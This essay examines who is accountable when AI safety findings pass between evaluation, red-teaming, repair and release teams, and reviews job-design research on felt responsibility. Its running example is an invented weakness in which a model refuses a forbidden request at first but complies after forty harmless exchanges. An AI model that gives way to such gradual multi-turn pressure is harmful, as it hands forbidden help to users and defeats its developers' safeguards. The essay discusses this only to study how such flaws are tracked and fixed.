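# Accountability for AI safety failures when evaluation, red-teaming and release are split across teams

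## How a model gets from testing to release, and what accountability means

Companies that develop large AI models test them for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before releasing them, and the larger companies divide this work among several teams. One team measures what a new model can do, and another tries to make it misbehave. Engineers on other teams fix the problems they find, and senior staff decide whether the model is released. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It is easy to assign when one person does the whole job, but harder when four or five teams have handled the same safety problem, and harder still when the company had seen the problem before.

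An *evaluation* is a structured test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. *Red-teaming* is an attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, in order to find weaknesses before others do. The *release decision* is the decision to make a model available, inside the company or to the public, with given safeguards.

The line between evaluation and red-teaming is loose. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, follow the US cybersecurity agency CISA in treating red-teaming as one part of testing and evaluation, while *Reality Check* (2025) presents it as a complement to conventional evaluation. In practice, evaluators score a model's answers to a prepared set of questions, while red-teamers are free to try whatever seems likely to work and change course partway through.

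Google's guide for developers, *Evaluate model and system for safety*, describes four kinds of safety testing and is unusually clear about who does each. Development evaluations run throughout training and compare the model with its launch criteria. A group outside the model development team runs "assurance" evaluations at key milestones, for governance and review. Specialist teams from safety, policy, security and other areas do the red-teaming, and independent experts from outside the company run the fourth kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes much the same process for a single model, with red-teamers from outside the development team and ethics and safety reviews before release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers back to that description.

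Other companies divide this work differently, and change how they divide it. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role. A month later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its work on catastrophic risks by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team that used to do this work.

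### One finding in five steps

Suppose a red-teamer at a large developer finds that the model refuses a forbidden request made at the start of a conversation but complies after forty exchanges of harmless talk on related subjects. This kind of failure is realistic. *Reality Check* warns of vulnerabilities that may appear only after multiple interactions, and Google DeepMind lists "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations" as one of the two main risks of Gemini 3 Pro.

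The first step is discovering the problem, which the red team does here. The evaluation team would have caught it only if its test set contained long conversations. Problems can also be discovered after release. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes how Google DeepMind staff both try to foresee risks and monitor incidents with systems already in use. When staff find a problem through monitoring, the remaining steps have to happen while the public is using the model.

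The finding then gets a severity rating. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a software platform that grades findings on a five-level scale from Critical to Info. The grade depends on how completely the model complied and on the category of the forbidden goal, so full compliance can rate as Critical on one topic and much lower on another. The platform also records the most effective attacking prompt, the model's response, and a link to the whole conversation. For the invented finding, the link matters most, because the model would refuse the final message if it were sent on its own. People also judge severity, and at a large developer this is usually the job of a safety or policy team. At Google DeepMind, staff check by hand the content that automated safety tests flag. For Gemini 3 Pro, they concluded that the apparent losses in safety were overwhelmingly false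 alarms or not egregious.

Somebody must then assign the problem to people who can repair it. This is normally a job for a manager who can call on engineers' time, and written procedures contain little about it. The platform's list of what a finding contains has six entries, none of which is the name of the person who will fix it. Majumdar and colleagues advise organisations to track issues, rank them by risk, mitigate them and verify the fixes. Their list also omits choosing who will do this work. Two documents prove little about what companies do in practice, but the omission is easy to make because a tracked issue looks as if somebody is already taking care of it.

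The fourth step is the fix, which can take two forms. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) separates further training of the model from measures around it, such as safety filters and conditional system instructions. For the invented finding, the team that trains the model could add long conversations to the training material, or the team that runs the filters could have a filter read the whole conversation rather than just the latest message. Because either repair might work, each team can reasonably believe that the other is better placed to act.

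The final step is a re-test before release. An assurance group or the original red team would usually replay the original conversation, try variations on it, and check that the fix has not broken something else, for instance by making the model refuse harmless requests late in a conversation. For some topics, the result must meet a fixed threshold. Google DeepMind, for example, reports that Gemini 3 Pro met launch thresholds for child safety that expert teams had developed. The results then go to whoever decides on release. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming becomes performative without this kind of loop from finding to verified fix.

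The five-step process with a different team at each step describes large developers. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming work in China and found that the same unit or person often handled both attacks and repairs. One engineer described staging simulated attacks with her team and then identifying where and how to fix the problems. Another participant tested, wrote a report and passed his suggestions to "relevant departments", which is closer to having separate teams. Eleven described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before public release. The sample includes university researchers and contractors, and more than half of the participants had under a year's experience, so it is weak evidence about the biggest laboratories. Timing matters in any organization,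 however, because a finding that requires retraining is much harder to deal with a week before launch than three months before.

### Where outside testers come in

Outsiders mostly take part in the first step, and sometimes in the last. According to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), for example, xAI gives third-party evaluators an early checkpoint (a saved version of the model) for testing and red-teaming. Google DeepMind (2026) has begun a pilot in which outside organisations test a model on confidential questions, under an arrangement that keeps the questions from being used to prepare later models.

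Some outside evaluators now have access to much more than the model. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, although it can require narrow redactions. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers do narrower work and need approval to publish.

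OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that CEO Sam Altman had pledged.

What an outside tester can learn about the hypothetical finding depends on their access. A tester with only an early checkpoint can report that the model complies after forty exchanges. One who works in the developer's offices may also learn whether anyone at the company already knew, and what they did about it. Neither can retrain the model, so the developer has to fix it.

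### Handoffs and owners

A *handoff* happens when one person or team passes work, information or authority over a problem to another. If a different team takes each step, the invented finding goes through five handoffs, from the red-teamer to the people who rate it, then to a manager, the engineers, the re-testers and whoever decides on release.

Work, information and authority may not pass between teams together. The red-teamer gives the engineers information but has no authority over them. The engineers may also get less information than she had, sometimes by design. Google, for example, strictly guards its test data and feeds only high-level insights from its assurance evaluations back into training, because a model trained on the test questions can pass the test and still have the weakness. But the engineers then have to fix a fault from a summary of it.

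An *owner* is the named person or team who must see a problem through to a verified fix and has the authority to do so. None of the people in the example is automatically the owner. The red-teamer understands the problem but cannot change the model. The engineers can change it, but they may consider their work done once they deliver a patch. The manager who assigned the work has forty other findings on the list. A company can staff all five steps well and still have nobody responsible for checking, in the week before launch, whether the long-conversation problem is gone.

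### Five meanings of "responsible"

Now suppose the company releases the model with the weakness still in it, and a user gets the forbidden help and injures someone. People may agree on these facts and still disagree about who was responsible, because the word "responsible" has several meanings. In *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, Vincent (2010) separates six concepts of responsibility and uses them to identify common sources of such disputes. Five meanings are worth separating for a safety failure inside a company, and in this case each could point to a different party.

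| Meaning | What it requires | Party in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Having caused the outcome | An act or omission that contributed to it | The training team, which used mostly short conversations |
| Holding the role | A position that assigns the task or outcome | The safeguards team, whose remit covers misuse of the model |
| Feeling responsible | A worker's own sense that the outcome is theirs to secure or answer for | The red-teamer who found the weakness |
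| Having to answer for it | Someone who can demand an explanation and attach consequences | The executive who approved the release |
| Being legally liable | A law under which a court or regulator can impose a penalty or damages | The company |

The training team helped cause the injury, but that alone does not make its members blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* uses the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. The training team is in a similar position if nobody told it about the finding.

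The safeguards team was responsible by role, but it may not have known about the finding if the manager sent it to the training team and the training team assumed that a filter would deal with it. The red-teamer did everything her job required and still feels responsible, though she had no power to stop the launch. The executive has to explain the decision to the board, perhaps relying on a one-page summary that listed the finding as "open, under review".

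Liability is the least settled of the five, since it depends on the country and the facts, and it might fall on another business that had built the model into its own product. After collecting public comments on this point, the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that developers and the businesses that deploy their models should both be accountable, and noted that existing laws may already specify how. Many commenters wanted responsibility to follow each party's role throughout the system's life. That principle works better for dividing responsibility among companies than among teams within one company. An injured person can sue the developer without knowing which of its teams had the finding, and a judgment against the company does not establish who on its staff should have acted.

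So five parties can be responsible for a problem that nobody is going to fix. Only an owner can prevent this, because an owner holds the role, has the authority that goes with it, and can expect questions about the result.

### Failures nobody foresaw and failures nobody fixed

A bad outcome does not by itself show that responsibility was missing. In one version of the story, no one at the company had thought to test long conversations, and the injured person's case was the first sign of trouble. That is a gap in testing, and it may be a serious one, but Majumdar and colleagues are right that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every problem. In the other version, the red-teamer recorded the finding in March, the company released the model in May, and the injury followed in June. Only this second kind of failure, where someone at the company knew of the problem and no one acted on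 it, can show that an owner was missing.

If the same thing happens with the next model, it is a *recurring failure*, meaning a failure of a kind the organisation had already seen or been warned of. The June injury is also a recurring failure, because of the warning in March.

A company can leave a risk unfixed and still be accountable for it. Majumdar and colleagues point out that organisations do not need to address every risk that red-teamers identify. If the executive had read the full finding, judged it rare and approved the release with extra monitoring, the executive could answer for that decision, even though it might have been a terrible one. The sign of an accountability failure is a finding that people knew about but neither fixed nor decided to leave alone.

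The other caution is that a general statement of risk should not count as a warning, because nearly every failure would then be a recurring one. Google DeepMind's line about multi-turn conversations is such a statement, and it leaves unclear whether the degradation concerns safety or only the quality of answers. A recorded conversation that reproduces the fault, with a severity rating, should count because someone could have acted on it.

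Splitting the work may itself cause responsibility to be lost, or only some ways of splitting it may do so. If the split itself is the cause, the remedy is to put testing, repair and release back under one team, though the testers would lose some independence. If the cause is a particular arrangement, such as giving one team the knowledge and another the authority, a company could keep its teams separate and change how findings move between them. Separate teams that reliably fix the failures they know about would be evidence against the first explanation, as would single teams that let known failures come back.

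## Task identity and task significance in job design

One argument that the split itself is to blame comes from research on job design, which studies how employers divide work into jobs and how workers respond. A job has high *task identity* when the worker completes a whole, identifiable piece of work with a visible outcome. The red-teamer in the invented case has a job with low task identity, because she finds a weakness, passes it on and may never hear of it again. According to the argument, she stops feeling responsible for whether anyone repairs it, and if every team handles only its own part, nobody feels responsible for the result.

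The job characteristics model, one of the most influential theories in organisational psychology, is the natural one to cite here. *Motivation through the Design of Work* (Hackman and Oldham, 1976) tested it on several hundred employees. Low task identity counts against a job in the model, but the model does not connect task identity with responsibility, so anyone who cites it in an argument about accountability has to supply that connection.

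### Five characteristics and three psychological states

Hackman and Oldham wanted to explain internal motivation, by which they meant feeling good after doing a job well and bad after doing it poorly. They thought it depended on three psychological states: finding the work meaningful, feeling responsible for its results, and knowing what those results are. Behson, Eddy and Lorenzet (2000) point out in *The Importance of the Critical Psychological States in the Job Characteristics Model* that the two researchers chose the states first, then looked for job features that could produce them and settled on five.

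| Characteristic of the job | Meaning | Psychological state it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | The job calls for different activities and skills | Meaningfulness |
| Task identity | The worker completes a whole piece of work with a visible outcome | Meaningfulness |
| Task significance | The job affects the lives or work of other people | Meaningfulness |
| Autonomy | The worker can decide when and how to do the work | Felt responsibility |
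| Feedback | Doing the work gives clear information about how well it is going | Knowledge of results |

Autonomy produces felt responsibility because a worker should feel that a success or failure is hers when it depends on her own efforts and decisions. If the result depends instead on the boss's instructions or a manual, she can blame a failure on them. Someone who assembles an entire radio by following a manual exactly has high task identity and low autonomy, and in the model she finds the work meaningful without feeling very responsible for it. A consultant who handles one small part of a project in her own way should feel responsible for that part, even if she sees little of the rest.

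The 1976 version of the Job Characteristics Model lists internal motivation, good performance, satisfaction, and low absenteeism and turnover as outcomes. According to *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model* (Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust, 2001), the 1980 version dropped absenteeism and turnover and added satisfaction with opportunities for growth. Neither list includes anything like repairing a problem the worker has already handed to someone else.

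Hackman and Oldham's definition of felt responsibility, which they call "experienced responsibility", is also narrower than it sounds. It is how far workers feel personally accountable for the results of their own work. A red-teamer's work is finding weaknesses, so she could report the highest possible responsibility for the quality of her attacks while having no opinion on whether the engineers fixed the weaknesses she found.

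### From a split task to a failure nobody fixes

In the job characteristics model, a job that loses task identity becomes less meaningful. The argument needs several more premises to show that less meaningful work could lead to a known weakness reaching the public.

- The workers have to experience their part as a fragment. A red-teamer may regard a reproducible attack with a clear write-up as a finished piece of work, much as a detective may regard an arrest as one.
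- Low task identity has to reduce felt responsibility as well as meaningfulness. Alternatively, the split has to take away autonomy too, for instance by leaving red-teamers with no say over what happens to their findings.
- The responsibility they lose has to be for the fate of the problem, and they have to lose enough of it that they stop chasing the fix.
- Nobody else can be in a position to make up for it. If the finding had an owner with authority over the repair, the red-teamer's feelings would matter much less.

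Research on job design is most useful for understanding the link between task identity and felt responsibility, which many of the early studies measured. It also provides some evidence on whether workers' performance varies with how they feel about their jobs, but it doesn't show whether a company has appointed an owner.

### Scoring a red-teamer's job

To measure the characteristics, the same two researchers wrote a questionnaire, which Hackman and Oldham describe in *The Job Diagnostic Survey*. Workers rate their own jobs on each characteristic from 1 to 7, and a formula combines the ratings into a "motivating potential score":

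Motivating potential score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Scores can range from 1 to 343. The table below shows the formula applied to invented ratings for four versions of the red-teamer's job. The last column is the sum of the five ratings, which can range from 5 to 35.

| Version of the job | Variety | Identity | Significance | Autonomy | Feedback | Score | Sum |
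|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She follows each finding through to the fix | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 142 | 27 |
| She hands findings over, and nothing else changes | 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 108 | 23 |
| She keeps the whole task but works from a script and gets little information about her results | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 34 | 22 |
| She hands findings over, works from a script and gets little information | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 18 |

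The job's score falls by about a quarter when she loses most of her task identity, and by about three quarters when she loses autonomy and feedback. Task identity has a smaller effect because it is one of three numbers in an average, while autonomy and feedback each multiply everything else. Starting from the first row, a one-point change in task identity changes the score by about 8 points, compared with about 28 for autonomy.

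On these numbers, a company could split the work without much loss, as long as its red-teamers kept their autonomy and got quick feedback. But the multiplication is one of the theory's weakest parts. Hackman and Oldham compared their formula with several alternatives, including a plain sum. The formula's score correlated at .46 with internal motivation and .49 with general satisfaction, while the sum correlated at .51 and .52. They called the differences negligible and admitted that their formula had not beaten simpler ones.

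Later researchers mostly prefer the sum to the multiplied score. Boonzaier and colleagues recommend the sum after reviewing several comparisons, including one of 1,193 male blue-collar workers in Ontario. They also mention a study of 94 nursing employees in which the multiplied score better detected differences in how people respond to their jobs, but the sample was small and the purpose specialised.

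When the ratings are summed, handing findings over lowers the job's score by 4 points, and losing autonomy and feedback lowers it by 5. That difference means little, because the second change also removes one more rating point. The formula is therefore not good evidence that task identity is unimportant. Both totals also estimate how motivating a job is, so they don't show how responsible the worker feels.

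### Task identity and felt responsibility

The individual links matter more here than the total. Hackman and Oldham collected questionnaires from 658 employees at seven businesses, in 62 different jobs that included blue-collar, white-collar and professional work. Supervisors and researchers also rated the jobs, and managers rated each employee's effort and the quality and quantity of their work.

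If the model were right, autonomy would predict felt responsibility well by itself and the other four characteristics would add little. Autonomy alone accounted for 17% of the differences between workers in felt responsibility, and adding the other four raised this to 33%. With all five in the equation, task identity had a weight of .17 and autonomy only .14, where a larger weight means a stronger link after allowing for the other characteristics. The model links task identity to meaningfulness instead, but its weight in predicting meaningfulness was only .05.

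The best evidence that fragmented work reduces felt responsibility comes from a failed prediction of the theory people would cite for this. Hackman and Oldham treated the failure as serious and suggested that autonomy ratings may partly summarise how complex a job is, which would make it hard to separate autonomy from a job's other good qualities.

The result has held up reasonably well. In *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model*, Fried and Ferris (1987) reviewed nearly 200 studies and found that the links between the job characteristics and the psychological states did not follow the model closely. According to Boonzaier and colleagues, task identity in that review was most strongly linked to felt responsibility, with a "90% credibility value" of .40, meaning that the true correlation should exceed .40 in nine settings out of ten. The corresponding value for autonomy was .61.

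The data behind this are limited because, as Behson and colleagues explain, only eight of the 76 studies in the statistical part of the 1987 review had measured the psychological states along with the rest of the model. They found thirteen such studies, with 8,964 participants. Felt responsibility correlated at .27 with task identity and at .39 with autonomy. These figures are lower than those from 1987 partly because Behson and colleagues did not correct for unreliable questionnaire scales. The standard correction, applied to the reliabilities they report, raises the .27 to about .40. However, a single study supplied 6,405 of the participants, so the average depends heavily on it, and the participants also include the 658 employees from the original research.

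The more important problem is that jobs with high task identity also tend to have high autonomy (the two correlate at .32 in the same thirteen studies). Some of the apparent effect of doing a whole task may therefore come from having more control over it. The correlation between task identity and felt responsibility is .27, but it falls to about .17 among workers with equal autonomy, as estimated from the published correlations. Squaring .17 gives the share of the differences that the two measures then have in common, about 3%.

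A 3% overlap is consistent with people feeling somewhat less responsible when they do only part of the work, and with loss of control making this worse, but it is too small to show that splitting the work destroys responsibility. In the invented case, a red-teamer who hands over her finding but can object to a poor fix probably feels more responsible than one who attends every meeting about it and decides nothing. Even this goes a little beyond the evidence, because the studies compare different jobs at a single point in time. They cannot rule out that workers who already feel responsible take on more of a task or come to see their part as more complete.

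People may also differ in how much autonomy matters to them. Hackman and Oldham compared employees in the top and bottom quarters for "growth need strength", or how much they wanted challenge and personal development from a job. Autonomy correlated with felt responsibility at .59 in the top quarter and .11 in the bottom quarter. The people who wanted growth most were typically young and well educated. If AI researchers resemble them, losing their say over a problem would reduce their sense of responsibility more than it would for most people. But this is a guess, because Boonzaier and colleagues found that later studies of the trait gave inconsistent results, and they seriously doubt that it works as the model requires.

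### Whether felt responsibility changes what people do

If splitting the work across teams lowers felt responsibility a little, that matters for safety only if people then act differently. Researchers disagree about how to read the same evidence on this. Fried and Ferris concluded that psychological states such as felt responsibility tend to carry the effect of job characteristics to personal outcomes such as satisfaction. Boonzaier and colleagues reviewed the research, including that study, and concluded that it generally does not support this conclusion. In their account, meaningfulness plays a prominent part in predicting outcomes, felt responsibility an intermediate part and knowledge of results almost none.

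Behson and colleagues fitted two versions of the model to their pooled data, one with the psychological states and one without. The version with the states explained more of the differences in internal motivation (38% against 32%) and in satisfaction (42% against 37%). The version without them did better on the standard measures for comparing such models, which penalise complexity. Behson and colleagues still keep the states, because without them most of the links from skill variety, task identity and task significance to the outcomes vanish, which they find implausible. Their judgement is reasonable, but it assumes that the theory is roughly right.

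These findings concern how workers feel about their jobs, and the results for performance are weaker. In the original study, task identity correlated at .25 with internal motivation but at only .15 with managers' ratings of the work, which means it explained about 2% of the variance in those ratings. Hackman and Oldham suggested that the gap arose because workers reported their motivation on the same questionnaire on which they described their jobs, which can inflate a correlation, while the performance ratings came from someone else.

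Later figures on performance vary a good deal. For the 1987 review, Boonzaier and colleagues give credibility values between 0 and .13 for the links between the five characteristics and job performance. They also report that a 1986 review by Stone found a correlation between job complexity and performance of .30 in eleven field studies and −.26 in three laboratory studies. People in the laboratories apparently did worse at more complex tasks, perhaps because such tasks are difficult to do well in the short time an experiment allows.

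The largest of these analyses, *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features* (Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, 2007), looks much more favourable. It pooled 259 studies with 219,625 participants. Motivational characteristics, a group that includes the original five, explained 25% of the differences in subjective performance (performance as somebody rates it) and 34% of those in job satisfaction. This need not contradict the earlier results, because the 25% is for the whole group and for rated performance. It doesn't estimate what a company would lose by reducing task identity alone. Social characteristics, such as how far workers depend on one another, explained a further 9% of the differences in subjective performance. The original model leaves these out, but they may be more relevant to a finding that has to pass through five teams.

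Florida State University's press release *Working hard or hardly working?* described the analysis as research on how outsourcing, offshoring and compartmentalising affect workers. A developer that splits its safety work is compartmentalising. But the pooled studies mostly compare people in different jobs at one time, and a developer would want to know what happens to the same people after a reorganisation. Hackman and Oldham acknowledged a similar gap in 1976, when nobody had yet tested their model in an actual job redesign project.

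A red-teamer's manager may well judge her performance by the number of attacks she discovers. A highly motivated red-teamer would then find more of them, and the list of unrepaired findings would grow. She would score well on every measure in this research even though the model was released in May with the long-conversation weakness from March. Parker (2014), in *Beyond motivation*, argues more generally that designing jobs to motivate people is necessary but insufficient. A better measure for safety work would be the share of known failures that the company had fixed, or consciously decided to accept, by the time of release. A study that recorded this share before and after a developer split its teams would do more to settle the argument than another correlation between job ratings and satisfaction.

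### Important work on a small part

The idea that fragmented work is demoralising applies poorly to red-teaming, because the stakes are often obvious. Someone who tests whether a model will help a user build a weapon can easily see why the answer matters. Task significance can be high even when task identity is very low. Hackman and Oldham give the example of a worker who tightens nuts on aircraft brakes. The task is a tiny part of an aircraft, but the worker is much more likely to find it meaningful than someone whose equally simple job is to fill boxes with paper clips.

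Oldham had worked on an assembly line, in a job with little variety or wholeness, and found it meaningful because other people depended on what he did. An earlier version of the theory did not account for this, and task significance was added later. In the scoring formula, task identity and task significance can make up for each other, so a job with 2 for identity and 6 for significance gets the same total from them as a job with 4 for each.

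In the thirteen studies that Behson and colleagues combined, task significance correlated more strongly than task identity with meaningfulness (.45 against .24) and slightly more strongly with felt responsibility (.33 against .27). High stakes may therefore preserve some of the concern that a red-teamer would otherwise lose by handing over her findings.

Adam Grant, an organisational psychologist, tested task significance in experiments, which are better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys. His subjects were mainly fundraisers who telephoned people to ask for donations. In a 2007 experiment, some callers met a person who had benefited from the money and others did not. In 2008, he gave callers information about how their work helped people, without changing the work. Grant, Fried and Juillerat (2012), summarising the experiments, report that in one of them new callers obtained about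 twice as many pledges in their first week as a control group. Callers in the control groups and in groups that got a different treatment did not change significantly on any measure of performance.

These results are striking for such small interventions, and they show that significance can motivate people without any change in how much of the task they do. But a pledge is easy to count, and a caller can secure one alone within minutes. In safety testing, the outcome is often an injury that does not happen, and the red-teamer cannot meet the user her finding protected because nobody knows who that is. Lifeguards, whom Grant studied in one of his 2008 experiments, are a somewhat closer comparison, since most of their shifts also pass without a rescue. But a lifeguard can rescue a swimmer directly, while a red-teamer who finds a problem has to wait for someone else to act on it.

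An AI developer could copy the method by showing its red-teamers real cases of harm. They might then search harder and find more weaknesses. To help with the weaknesses already found, the developer would probably do better to tell each red-teamer what happened to her findings. This would increase feedback and restore some task identity, because she would see the outcome, without recombining the teams. She would still need a way to object if she learned that nothing had been done.

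### Ratings by workers, and work that crosses teams

Nearly all of this research except Grant's relies on workers' descriptions of their own jobs. This is a common objection to it, but the objection is weaker than it looks for the job characteristics. Workers' ratings had a median correlation of .65 with outside observers' ratings in Hackman and Oldham's study, and Boonzaier and colleagues cite a similar figure of .63 from the 1987 review. That review also found that workers' descriptions changed in the expected direction when researchers changed a job.

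An observer cannot check how responsible a worker feels. When a worker reports both high task identity and high felt responsibility, she may be expressing the same opinion twice, that she has a good job. Boonzaier and colleagues quote one critic who thought the questionnaire's items on job characteristics and on psychological states measured basically the same thing. That is probably too harsh, since the items do not all correlate equally, but the possible overlap suggests that even the modest figures for task identity are somewhat too high.

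The samples are also old, and none of the people in them tested AI models. The thirteen studies that measured the whole job characteristics model appeared between 1975 and 1995 and covered engineers, teachers, salespeople, managers, Navy personnel and others. *Placing job characteristics in context*, which pooled ratings from 1975 onwards, found that workers on average now perceive more skill variety and autonomy in their jobs. A red-teamer who plans her own attacks probably has more freedom than most of the people in the early samples, so she would lose more if the company made her follow a script.

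The model's most serious limit is that it offers no explicit guidance on designing work for teams whose members depend on one another. Hackman and Oldham, who designed it for people who work more or less independently, warned of this themselves. Their questionnaire does include a supplementary rating for "dealing with others", which Boonzaier and colleagues say is meant to alert whoever redesigns a job that a whole set of connected jobs may need attention. But the rating does not count toward the score, and few researchers have studied it.

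Hackman and Oldham asked how to design a group task so that every member sees it as high in autonomy and feels substantially responsible for what the group produces, and they thought the question had no simple answer. It is harder still at an AI developer, because the people who handle the same finding may never have thought of themselves as a group. The red-teamer can have complete freedom in how she attacks the model, and the engineer in how he repairs it. Both would rate their autonomy at 7, even though neither would have any say in whether the repair is in the released version.

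## When workers feel responsible for a problem that others also see

Some workers keep following up on a problem after they have handed it over. The job characteristics model does not explain this well, because it covers only the responsibility workers feel for the results of their own work. Moses Kiggundu, a management researcher at Carleton University, extended the model by treating responsibility for other people's results as a separate feeling with its own cause.

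### Work that others depend on

*Task Interdependence and the Theory of Job Design* (Kiggundu, 1981) distinguishes jobs by the direction in which work flows. A job has high *initiated* interdependence if other people need its output to do their own work, and high *received* interdependence if it needs other people's output. In a two-soldier anti-aircraft crew, for example, the soldier who passes the shells has initiated interdependence and the one who loads them has received interdependence. A job can be high in both, as when the engineer who repairs the long-conversation weakness needs the red-teamer's write-up and the re-testers need the repair.

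In *Task Interdependence and Job Design*, Kiggundu (1983) expected autonomy to make people feel responsible for their own results, and initiated interdependence, where other people's work depends on theirs, to make them feel responsible for those people's results. Kiggundu tested this with questionnaires from 138 head-office employees of a Canadian life insurance company. The table gives the correlations between four features of their jobs and the two feelings of responsibility.

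| Feature of the job | Responsibility for one's own results | Responsibility for the results of people who depend on one's work |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | .53 | .52 |
| Task identity | .31 | .16 |
| Initiated interdependence | .15 | .32 |
| Received interdependence | .05 | .18 |

Roughly as the theory predicted, initiated interdependence correlated twice as strongly with responsibility for others' results as with responsibility for one's own. Autonomy unexpectedly correlated about equally with both. Kiggundu estimated that autonomy accounted for 31% of the differences in felt responsibility for others' results and initiated interdependence for 12%, though the effect of initiated interdependence narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

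The row for task identity bears on the argument that splitting the work destroys responsibility. People who did a whole piece of work felt more responsible for their own results (.31), but only slightly more responsible for other people's (.16). With 138 participants, the difference may be partly chance. If it is real, giving the red-teamer a more complete job would mainly make her care more about her attacks. To make her care about the engineer's repair, the company would do better to show her how much he relies on what she gives him.

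How responsible workers feel for others' results also varies with how those others rely on them. Feeling responsible correlated at .39 with supplying something that others needed for their work, but at only .11 with the breadth of a job's connections with other jobs. A red-teamer who copies ten teams into a report may therefore feel little responsibility for what any of them does with it. She would probably feel more responsible for what one engineer does if he cannot reproduce the fault without her help.

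Kiggundu also predicted that received interdependence, which means depending on others to do one's own work, would demotivate people. He cited older studies of coal mining, in which miners who depended heavily on others refused to accept responsibility for production. At the insurance company, however, received interdependence had almost no relationship with motivation or satisfaction. This is mildly reassuring about the engineers who receive the finding, although Kiggundu suspected that his scale for received interdependence was weak.

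### Going beyond the job

A red-teamer who feels responsible for the repair still has to act. She might ask the engineer how the work is going, or later complain to his manager. Organisational psychologists call this *extra-role behaviour*, meaning useful work beyond a person's formal duties.

Pearce and Gregersen (1991), in *Task Interdependence and Extrarole Behavior*, studied felt responsibility among 290 health-care and administrative employees in two hospitals. Employees described how much their work and other people's work depended on each other, and supervisors reported on the employees' extra-role behaviour. The results fitted a model in which interdependence makes people feel responsible, which leads them to do more than their job requires.

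This is better evidence than most research on job characteristics and performance provides, because someone other than the worker reported the behaviour. It still doesn't establish whether the helping came first. People who often help their colleagues may come to feel responsible for them, or notice more of the ways their jobs are connected.

*Exploring organizationally directed citizenship behaviour reciprocity or 'It's my job'?*, a survey of 387 hospital employees, compares two other reasons why employees may do more than their duties. They may want to reciprocate the organisation's fair treatment, or they may think of the extra work as part of the job. The difference matters for safety work because a red-teamer who pushes for fixes to reciprocate fair treatment may stop after a bad pay review.

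### "It's not my job"

Sharon Parker and her colleagues at the University of Sheffield studied where factory workers draw the boundaries of their jobs. Parker (1994), in *Towards a new approach to job design research within modern manufacturing*, quotes an operator in a traditional company: "once I've done my job then its on to the next person". He said he lost contact with it after that. The invented red-teamer could say the same about a finding.

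To measure these boundaries, Parker developed a questionnaire on *production ownership*, the extent to which workers see production problems beyond their own narrow task as their personal concern. Workers rated how far problems such as dissatisfied customers, methods that cause a lot of rework, or colleagues who fail to coordinate would concern them personally, from 1 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a large extent"). The instructions said that some of the problems might not concern them, so that they would feel free to say so.

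Two details of the design make the measure more convincing. Parker asked about concern instead of influence, because a worker's answer about influence would also depend on supervisors and resources. She also included problems that would bother almost anyone, such as receiving poor materials or being unable to earn the maximum bonus. If workers' concern about the other problems changed but their concern about these did not, that would suggest they had changed their view of what their jobs included and were not simply agreeing with everything.

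Parker then compared companies that had reorganised in different ways. One introduced Kaizen, a Japanese approach to continuous improvement, without giving operators more control over their work, and their outlook did not change. Another reorganised production around product lines and gave operators more autonomy. Comparisons between groups and over time both suggested that its operators had come to see their jobs more broadly.

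Parker, Wall and Jackson (1997), in *That's not my job*, drew a similar conclusion from two field studies. New production practices alone could lead workers to accept the company's strategy, such as its focus on customers, but workers took a broader view of their own role only if the company also introduced autonomous ways of working. The article and the thesis come from the same programme of research, so they should count as one line of evidence. This evidence is useful because the research followed people through a reorganisation, which few studies of job characteristics do.

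An AI developer might make the same mistake as the Kaizen company. It could hold training on shared responsibility for safety, and its red-teamers might sincerely agree with it. But Parker's results suggest that few of them would come to see an unfinished fix as their problem if they still had no say in what happened to their findings.

A broader view of the job may also be of little use without control. *That is my job*, a later pair of studies, found that workers with a more flexible view of their role performed better in jobs with high autonomy but not in jobs with low autonomy, probably because people in tightly controlled jobs cannot act on their concern. In her thesis, Parker gives the example of a large pile of unfinished stock. A hard-working employee might simply work through it, while one who understands the production system would ask why it had built up and try to stop it happening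 again. An engineer who patches one reported conversation after another resembles the first employee, and he may need someone else's permission to act like the second.

### Feeling that a problem is "mine"

The word "ownership" has another meaning in this research. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks (2001), in *Toward a theory of psychological ownership in organizations*, argue that employees can feel that a product, an idea, a team or a whole company is theirs even though they have no legal claim to it. A person can have this feeling without owning a safety problem in the sense of having the authority and duty to see it fixed. A manager can also give someone authority over a problem that the person has no interest in.

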